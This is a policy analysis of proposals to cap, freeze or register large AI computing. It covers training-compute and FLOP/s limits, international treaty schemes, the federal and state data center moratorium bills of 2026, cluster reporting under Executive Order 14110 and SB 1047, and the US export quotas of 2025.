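A limit of 10^16 FLOP/s would have been extremely strict. According to the same leaked account, OpenAI needed about 128 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed. Together, those chips are rated at almost 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the limit could have outlawed the normal way of running GPT-4, which was already on sale. Aguirre also worried that consumer hardware would reach the limit. A top gaming card in 2024 was only about 30 times slower, and he calculated that such cards might get there in about a decade.

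The higher thresholds of 2025 remove both problems. However, in the chapter that sets them, Aguirre gives no calculation for 10^20 FLOP/s, and the comparison with human speed no longer supports the number. The new limits fit each other better. A system at the speed limit would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations, and the two reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio. Aguirre notes that a cluster at the lower speed would reach the lower total in several months. He may have chosen the upper pair in the same way, in which case the speed limit is roughly the speed of a machine built for the largest legal training run.

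The change in the training limit is harder to reconcile with his argument. In 2024 Aguirre wrote that a tenfold difference in training could be like the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. He wanted to stop near the level of GPT-4 because the next generation, or the one after it, might be the point of no return. The 2025 ceiling allows 50 times GPT-4's training computation. By then, the largest existing models would have exceeded a ceiling of 10^26.

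Proposals that set the forbidden training run just above the present frontier generally share this weakness. If governments don't adopt such a limit quickly, its author must either ask companies to give up models they already sell or raise the number. Scher and colleagues chose the first course and Aguirre the second. Raising the number made his proposal easier to accept but allowed larger models than he had wanted to allow a year earlier, and the 2025 chapter gives no new evidence that people could control them.

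Better algorithms also weaken the limit over time. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a model that took 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would take about 10^26 two and a half years later. He admits that a computation limit wouldn't stay useful for very long at that rate, and he proposes letting the agency keep lowering it.

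### Treaties that ban large runs outside one laboratory

Aguirre would apply his limits to everyone. Some other proposals would ban large training runs except those carried out by a single international body.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an early example, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists it among plans for concrete international measures. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal does not set specific rules for enforcing a ban on large training runs.

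Miotti also worked with Akash Wasil on a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. The draft defines compute as the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI. This definition is broad enough to cover data centers that only run finished models, which a limit on training runs would not affect.

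*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international bodies to keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. The third phase would be scientific work on AI that people can control. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralized than his own, since it would send all frontier development through one international entity and rely on outright prohibitions. He endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his.

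In a separate brief for governments, ControlAI proposes that a national regulator require a license for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks. Aguirre would require only registration at that total and would set his ban at 10^27 FLOP. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that would also use a computation threshold to trigger oversight. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models and their information security, according to the review's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

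A 2025 proposal for a global "compute pause button" concentrates on enforcement. It calls for chips with tamper-proof ceilings on total FLOP, restrictions on how chips connect to one another, and licenses that chips can check without an internet connection. Governments would track chips, components and users, and could set production quotas. These controls could enforce almost any limit, including Aguirre's numbers or much lower ones.

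In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, reject a ban on new data centers in the United States because it wouldn't address the risks of AI directly and developers could still build dangerous systems. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. The speed of existing sites supports their objection, since an owner who can perform 10^27 operations in 16 days doesn't need a new building to train a very large model. But a prohibition on superintelligence needs some test that officials can apply before the system exists, and ControlAI's own licensing plan uses training computation for that purpose.

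### Would an exempt laboratory be any safer?

A training run that is too dangerous for a company seems too dangerous for an international laboratory as well. The laboratory would use the same kind of chips and algorithms, and it would face the same unsolved problem of making a very capable AI do what people intend. One reader of the draft treaty objected that a government cannot coherently call a technology too dangerous to build and then let a more responsible group build it.

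Aguirre's 2024 essay supports the objection, although he later endorsed a plan with such a laboratory. He argues that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI care about what people want, and public employees would face the same problem as private ones. Even a system that did care about human welfare would sometimes have to disobey harmful orders, so its operators wouldn't fully control it.

An institution that held a perfectly obedient superhuman AI would face a political danger that a smaller company might not. Aguirre expects outside governments to see this as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy the system. Countries could avoid this only by creating a stable, shared center of power that all of them trusted, and in 2024 he saw no such institution, either existing or in prospect. China's participation is an obvious test, and one critic who studied *A Narrow Path* from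 the standpoint of Chinese politics concluded that the plan makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

The best reply is that exempting a single laboratory is safer because it has no competitors and can go slowly, even though its machines are just as dangerous. A company that stops to investigate a worrying result may lose its market to a competitor, and a country that does so may fear for its security. If only one laboratory may do the work, it can stop for a year without anyone overtaking it. Its staff can also study smaller systems first and abandon a design they don't understand.

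That reply works only if the laboratory goes slowly. Its members would fund it partly in the hope of medicines, wealth and military security, and they could press for results much as investors do. Theft of the finished model would also undo much of the benefit.

A stricter rule would exempt particular computations instead of an institution. One published proposal would permit a computation above its upper threshold only if a supermajority of an expert board accepted its safety case and every country in the agreement consented, so any one country could veto the run. Aguirre similarly suggests waiting for safety guarantees at the level of proof before raising his limits. Under either rule, an international laboratory would have to meet a standard before it trained the model.

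MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* are more vulnerable to the objection to the extent that they rely on who runs the laboratory. The exemption also affects any limit on facilities, because the permitted laboratory would need a site larger than anyone else could legally own. If the agreement collapsed, the country hosting that site could seize the world's most powerful computing cluster and the staff who knew how to use it.

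## Freezing growth at today's level: moratoria stated in megawatts

Scher et al. and Aguirre had to guess how much computation is dangerous before they could set a limit. A freeze avoids that guess by stopping growth at the industry's current level while governments write rules. Its numerical threshold only defines which sites it covers, so a low threshold doesn't imply that small sites are dangerous.

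The main example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June. The bill would let Colossus 2 keep running but bar anyone from building a new AI site of 25 megawatts.

### Why stop at the present level

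The sponsors mainly want time. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI, and the stated aim is to slow AI development until democracy can catch up. Companies can build a large data center in months, while a major law may take years. Without a freeze, companies would build the sites before Congress passed the rules, and owners who had spent billions would fight any rule that made the sites less useful.

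A freeze also doesn't take away anything people already use. People can support it without knowing at what size sites become dangerous, if they think today's risks are tolerable but are unwilling to accept whatever sites ten times larger would make possible.

However, the present level is an arbitrary limit, set by the size sites happen to have reached when the law passes. A freeze comes too late if today's sites can already train a dangerous model, and if they are far from being able to, the country gives up years of useful computing for little safety. Proposals based on breakout time are meant to avoid this problem by tying the limit to how quickly inspectors could catch a violation.

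Companies could also stockpile chips during a freeze and install them all when it ended. Chips lose value every year, so few companies would buy many that they couldn't use yet. Stockpiling is therefore mostly a problem if they expect the freeze to be short.

### Which sites the federal bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* counts buildings and equipment as one data center if the same company or group of companies owns or operates them and they stand on a single site, or on sites that are adjacent "or otherwise connected". The number of tenants makes no difference, so a landlord can't avoid the limit by renting a 25-megawatt building to five customers. The bill doesn't define "connected", so it's unclear whether a fiber-optic link between distant buildings is enough.

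Such a site is an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that the site develops or runs AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale" and sets no numerical threshold for this test, so a 5-megawatt site that served a popular chatbot would probably meet it.

The other test is about equipment, and a site can meet it without ever running an AI model. The site must have a rated capacity or peak load of more than 20 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 to 12,000 H100s. It must also have either racks designed to receive at least 20 kilowatts each or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware.

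The power figure in the equipment test exempts small server rooms. Because the bill counts rated capacity as well as actual load, an owner can't exempt a large site by running it at half power. The rack and cooling conditions are meant to exclude ordinary data centers. Two standard H100 servers draw 20.4 kilowatts, so a rack that holds both exceeds the rack threshold, while racks for storage or web hosting usually need much less. Liquid cooling is a separate sign of densely packed chips.

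The equipment test would still cover some sites that have little to do with AI. The bill has no exemption for government or research, so a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would count as an AI data center if it drew more than 20 megawatts.

A company that openly trains or serves large models falls under the use test at almost any size. The 20-megawatt figure therefore matters mainly when officials can't show what a site is for, or when a developer is building a large hall and hasn't yet chosen its customers.

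### What would stop and what would end the freeze

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of an AI data center. Work on half-finished buildings would have to stop. Existing sites could keep running, but their owners couldn't upgrade them. The bill doesn't define upgrading. Replacing old chips with faster ones would presumably count, even if the site drew no more power, but replacing a broken chip with a newer model is harder to classify. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes the ban as applying to "new" projects, which understates its scope.

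The Secretary of Energy could enforce the freeze with subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits, but the bill sets no fines. It would require quarterly public reports on every AI data center, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, among other things. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a site has or which models it trains.

Congress would have to do two things to end the freeze. One is to pass laws that meet a long list of conditions:

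- The federal government must review AI products and approve them before release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and policies must prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs.
- New or upgraded data centers must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities affected must have the power to reject them.

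The other is to state expressly that the moratorium is over, so that a company can't argue in court that some new AI law has already ended it.

Read literally, the conditions could keep the freeze in place for a very long time, since it's hard to see how a law could ensure that AI displaces nobody. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law even if they were unmet, so the conditions are better understood as the sponsors' opening demands.

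None of the conditions limits the size of a site or a training run. Once the freeze ended, a company could build a data center ten times the size of Colossus 2 if it met the rules on bills, pollution and labor. The safety review would apply only when a company released a product, so the company could train a more dangerous model and use it internally without review.

### The export clause

A freeze in one country gives companies a reason to build in another. To counter this, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage, as well as transfers between or within foreign countries.

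The ban would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States had the required laws. Probably no other country would have all of them either, so the ban would at first stop nearly all American exports for AI, including those to close allies.

Sanders's office argues that this clause would end a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The clause would make it harder for American companies to move their projects abroad. But foreign companies could keep using the chips they already had, and China could keep making its own. The clause would give other countries a reason to copy American rules only if they needed American hardware more than they disliked the rules.

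### Prospects in Congress

The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Most people dismissed the idea out of hand, one of the group's directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but two months later Sanders endorsed a national halt. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, reports that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so.

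Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day he introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed no further action as of late August. The House version, which had nine cosponsors at introduction, has the same definition, freeze and export clause. It went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* shows. When Sanders announced his bill, an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

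The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both chambers, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass it, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also called for a national moratorium. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the first Republican senator to do so, according to a Washington Examiner report reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page.

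Even so, the current bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto any bill that passes.

### New York and Maine

New York already has a freeze under Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026. The order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more (quoted in Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*). Fifty megawatts can power about 25,000 to 29,000 H100s.

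Hochul describes the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no end date. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying the effects on the power grid, water, air and host communities. The order exempts some sites, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education.

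The state legislature had already passed a stricter measure on June 4. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop new environmental permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more for one year after it took effect. It exempts sites already under construction, which the federal bill would halt, and sites that public research institutions control for research. It also allows the agency to modify or renew existing permits.

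Smaller sites would face lighter requirements. All data centers of 1 megawatt or more would have to meet state efficiency goals. At those of 5 megawatts or more, builders would have to pay prevailing wages, and owners would have to buy or generate renewable electricity, starting at a third of their consumption in 2030 and rising to 90 percent in 2040.

Under the act, permits could resume after 12 months, but the state would have 18 months to finish the environmental report that is supposed to guide new rules. For up to six months, the agency could approve large sites without the final report.

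*New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the act was on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2, 2026. That summer, the law firm Hodgson Russ had written in *Governor Hochul signs first statewide data center moratorium in the U.S* that it expected her to veto the act by the end of the year because she had issued her own order instead.

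The choice between 20 and 50 megawatts may affect few of the projects that worry the legislature most. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a total demand of 9,682 megawatts. They average about 346 megawatts each, almost seven times the higher threshold. The lower threshold matters more for developers who might otherwise build several 49-megawatt sites.

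Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's did. The bill, LD 307, would have banned the construction of data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027 (AlgeriaTech, *The Federal Moratorium Proposal*). It never took effect because Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

| Measure | Sites covered | What stops | Until | Status in early December 2026 |
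|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Any site running or developing AI at scale, or more than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Construction and upgrading | Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends the freeze | In committee |
| New York order | 50 MW or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | The state finishes its study, in about a year | In force |
| New York act | 20 MW or more | New state environmental permits | One year after taking effect | Awaiting the governor's decision |
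| Maine's LD 307 | More than 20 MW | Construction | November 2027 | Vetoed |

### Electricity bills or dangerous AI

New York's measures address the effects of data centers on their neighbors. Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, damage to the water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The legislature's definition of a data center doesn't mention AI and includes sites for web hosting and data processing.

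The federal bill responds to several concerns. It opens with ten warnings, mostly from technology executives. Six are about jobs, and one cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill also quotes a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Yet most of the conditions for ending the freeze concern work, money and the environment.

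The emphasis has also shifted since March, when Sanders's office listed threats to "the future of humanity" among the harms that the law should prevent. The announcement from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability", although the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the original words.

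A limit in megawatts suits concerns about the grid better than concerns about dangerous AI, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The federal bill partly deals with this by freezing upgrades. New York's order would not stop a site that already has its permits from installing faster chips.

Supporters' motives also affect when they would end a freeze. Hawley's spokesperson said he wanted a moratorium until Congress guaranteed that data centers wouldn't raise electricity rates. If developers paid for a separate power plant for every new site, Hawley's condition would be met, but people worried about superintelligence would have gained only a delay. A coalition broad enough to pass a freeze might therefore split over what should replace it.

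### The case against a freeze

Opponents mostly argue that a moratorium would cause economic loss. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a national moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. In New York, a vice president of the state's Business Council called the legislature's demands "expansive and unworkable". The president of a pipe workers' union objected only to the pause, because his members had trained for years to build data centers and wanted the jobs, as Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reports.

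In *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that AI companies shouldn't pass their infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers, but that a national halt was a blunt and costly remedy. He would instead make developers pay the extra costs of power. That would address the complaint about bills well, but it wouldn't address the dangers of AI.

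Another objection is that developers will build elsewhere. A freeze in one state doesn't reduce the demand for computing, so a company that can't build in New York may build in Pennsylvania. New York would then lose the jobs and tax revenue, and the same AI models would still be built.

The record of local bans supports this objection. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria in March 2026, and by October there were over 300. According to an October 2026 finding, all these bans had delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected in 2027. Many towns may have banned data centers that nobody planned to build there, and developers could usually choose another town.

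This strongly suggests that scattered bans hardly slow the industry as a whole, though they may still protect the towns that pass them. It is weak evidence about a national freeze, because developers could not avoid one by moving to another American town. The count could also miss projects that developers moved before announcing a site.

### Freezing models instead of buildings

People worried mainly about dangerous AI could propose freezing the abilities of models instead of the size of computing facilities. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A similar freeze today would forbid training any model more capable than the best existing one.

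A freeze on models would let companies build as many data centers as they liked to run existing models, so fewer services and construction jobs would be lost than under a freeze on buildings, but it would not help with electricity bills. A freeze on buildings would let laboratories keep improving their models with the chips they have. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, two years of progress would help the laboratories as much as a ninefold increase in computation.

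A freeze on models addresses the danger more directly but is harder to enforce. Regulators would probably have to set a ceiling on training computation and keep lowering it as algorithms improved. They would also have to decide whether the frontier includes models that companies have trained but not released.

A freeze on buildings also protects the leading companies from competition, while a freeze on models would make them wait for every other company to catch up. A dozen companies might then have models as capable as the best one. That would be fairer to latecomers, but more companies would be able to break the rule, and inspectors would have to watch more of them.

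## Registration without a cap

Officials can't freeze or cap sites they don't know about. Some researchers therefore want governments to register large sites first and decide on limits later. Owners would have to report their sites but could keep building.

The main argument for a register is that it would be useful under almost any later policy. Egan and Heim (2023) make this argument about cloud computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They say a government first has to know who is using the chips, whether it goes on to ban some customers or only monitors them. Officials would also learn which companies are working at the frontier, and would gain experience with a technology they may later have to regulate.

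A register requires little paperwork overall if it covers few companies. When the U.S. Commerce Department proposed one in 2024, it estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months' work for one employee.

Like a freeze, a register does not require supporters to guess how large a site must be to be dangerous. They still have to guess which sites are worth knowing about, but a wrong guess does less harm. A threshold that is too low makes some harmless companies fill in forms. Officials will miss sites they should have known about if the threshold is too high, but they can lower it later.

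### The American cluster test

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The department was supposed to define such clusters and update the definition regularly. Until it did, the requirement applied to clusters of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Aguirre later used the same speed as a cap.

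Because the test used theoretical speed, an owner couldn't avoid it by running the chips slowly. But the order didn't specify how many bits each number in a calculation should have. The threshold was about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits. NVIDIA also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros. An official who used the sparse 8-bit speed would have required registration at about 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the 16-bit threshold.

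The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Commerce said in its notice that the government needed to know how many companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, partly so that it could decide whether to stimulate the development of such models. A government could have used the list of sites either to expand AI computing or to restrict it.

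### Why the test included network speed

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. One link of 100 gigabits per second can carry the whole model in 16 seconds, while an office connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 27 minutes. Ten thousand such exchanges would take about two days on the fast link and half a year on the slow one. Real clusters use many links at once, but slow links still delay them.

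The network condition therefore distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of separate computers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be preparing a large training run.

The order counted machines that were "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. Without the word "transitively", an owner could have argued that most pairs of machines in the building weren't connected.

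The condition works less well for finding sites that run finished models. Separate copies of a model can answer separate questions without exchanging much data, so an owner could split 200,000 H100s into four groups with only slow links between them. At 16-bit precision, no group would reach the threshold, even though the site could still run a very large number of AI systems.

### How Commerce would have changed it

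Commerce began on January 26, 2024, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed regular reports and a revised test. By then, California's legislature had put a similar test into SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 |
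|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (operations per second) | 10^20 | More than 10^20, without sparsity | At least 10^20 |
| Network links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Must be in one data center | Yes | No | No |
| Duty | Report the cluster | Report every quarter | Check large customers |

Excluding sparse calculations ruled out the lowest reading of the threshold, but Commerce still didn't say how many bits per number to assume. Dropping the single-data-center requirement mattered more, because an owner could no longer avoid the test by spreading one fast network over several buildings. Commerce didn't explain in the notice why it raised the minimum network speed. The higher minimum would probably have exempted few large new sites, since NVIDIA's H100 servers have network cards that run at 400 gigabits per second.

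Companies would have had to email BIS every quarter about any cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The rule would also have covered the foreign branches of American companies.

The proposed rule listed topics that these questions had to cover, including training plans, safety tests and the protection of finished models. The list didn't mention a cluster's location or total speed, both of which the executive order required owners to report, but BIS could have added them.

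President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

### Why 10^20?

The cluster threshold fits neatly with the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations. At 50 percent utilization, a site at the limit would reach that total in

10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.50 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

This would have been a reasonable justification, since the register would then list every site that could complete a reportable training run in just over three weeks. But neither the order's reporting section nor Commerce's notice gives this reason, or any other, for choosing 10^20. The fit could also be a coincidence, since both thresholds are powers of ten and at full speed the site would need exactly a million seconds.

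The threshold is too high to identify every site that could carry out a reportable run. Leading runs last two to four months, so a site much smaller than the threshold could complete one. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the order would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. They estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At 16-bit speed, the same run would need only about 38,000.

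Neither site would have to register if officials counted 16-bit operations. The developer would still have to report the training run, but if it didn't, officials would have no record of a site where such a run could be taking place.

The gap was larger for biological models. The order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, once training used more than 10^23 operations, but it did not lower the registration threshold for the clusters that could train them. A cluster of a thousand H100s, about a hundredth of the size that triggered registration, could perform that many operations in a little over two days at 50 percent utilization.

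### Checks on cloud customers

A register of owners doesn't show who rents the chips. To fill part of this gap, the executive order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. By default, a large model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. The order didn't call for similar reporting on American customers.

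California's SB 1047 would have covered customers from anywhere. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, applies to anyone who operates a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second. The operator didn't have to register the cluster. But if a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, the operator had to:

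- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose,
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model,
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request, and
- be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly.

The cluster threshold left a loophole here too. A customer could have trained a covered model in 90 days on a cluster of 60,000 H100s, and at 16-bit speed its operator would not have had to perform any of these checks. The fine for an operator's first violation would also have been small, at most $50,000, or 0.05 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, although fines for related violations could have totaled as much as $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

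Egan and Heim had proposed customer checks a year earlier without any threshold for the size of a site. The checks would apply based on the total computation a customer bought, with the threshold initially set at about the amount developers had used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total from their bills without looking at anyone's data. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export.

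A customer could evade a limit on total computation by dividing the work among cloud companies. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model in five stages of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, each with a different company. The model would end up above the limit, but no single company would see a total large enough to report. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, although American antitrust law may restrict them. Heim and colleagues recommend recording speed as well as total computation. To finish within a few months, the developer would have to rent a very fast cluster at every stage, and each company can see how fast its own cluster is. This is a good reason to have a threshold in FLOP/s even if the main concern is total FLOP.

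Cloud companies may also be able to tell training from other work without reading a customer's code. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy from measurements of the chips. But the researchers had mostly run the programs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a real data center. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

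Banks' decades of experience with similar checks suggest that reporting rules don't work without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did customers' attempts to evade it. Complying with financial crime rules now costs American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year. Checks on AI customers would be cheap only if they covered very few customers.

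### Thresholds in megawatts

The European Union already requires reports from far smaller sites, though for a different purpose. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 345 H100s. Owners must report figures such as energy use, water use and waste heat every year. The directive exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection.

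The European threshold is almost 300 times lower than the American one at 16 bits. However, it covers all data centers, and owners don't have to report how many AI chips they have, so officials would still have to find out which sites do AI work.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order defined a "data center project" as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI (Federal Register, 2025), enough for roughly 50,000 to 59,000 H100s. Projects above this threshold qualify for faster federal permits. The Trump administration had thus replaced a threshold that imposed reporting duties, meant for monitoring large sites, with one meant to help companies build them.

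### The export quotas of January 2025

The American government came closest to numerical caps on AI chips in an export rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last week of the Biden administration. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) divides the world into three groups: the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose buyers could expect approval; China and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect refusal; and all other countries, which each got a quota.

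BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 15,840 at both 16 bits (990 × 16) and 8 bits (1,980 × 8), so the unit avoids the ambiguity in the executive order.

| Who | Quota in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Each country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
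| The same, with security assurances from its government | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 |
| Each approved company in each country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

The company quotas were for "national validated end users", companies that met strict security conditions and had approval to operate in a particular country. Their chips didn't count toward the country's quota, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. A country with three such companies could therefore have had 960,000 H100s by 2027 on top of its own quota of 50,000. Small orders needed no license.

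Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader status. Under it, they could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

These quotas controlled how much computing power each country had, but none of them limited a single site. In 2027 an approved company could have put all 320,000 H100s in one building, which would need about 464 megawatts of IT power. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in one building in India or Brazil, and a site in the United States could have been any size. BIS set no site limit even though it said it wanted to reduce the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and the largest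 clusters.

The rule did include a kind of register. Approved companies would have reported their chips at each facility twice a year, and those with the broader status would have notified BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data center in a new location. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

A draft replacement appeared in early 2026. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that foreign buyers would again have needed American licenses, and quoted an industry source calling the draft "diffusion 2.0". An analysis from Fudan University concluded that any project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed prior approval. This would have resembled a facility limit more closely than the country quotas did, because it applied to individual projects. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly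 Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, said that for exports of 200,000 chips or more, the foreign government might have had to invest in American data centers or give security assurances.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

### Can a register stop anything?

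One objection to a register is that it doesn't prevent anyone from doing anything dangerous. An owner can report a site accurately and train a catastrophic model there without breaking the reporting law. Officials may also learn about a run too late. Under Commerce's proposal, a company that filed on April 15, decided the next day to start a run, and finished it in 23 days wouldn't have had to report it until July 15, about two months after the model was finished.

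A register could create security risks, since a list of the most powerful AI sites would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. BIS called the information it planned to collect extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it. The Defense Production Act would have made the information confidential, but that would not have protected it from theft.

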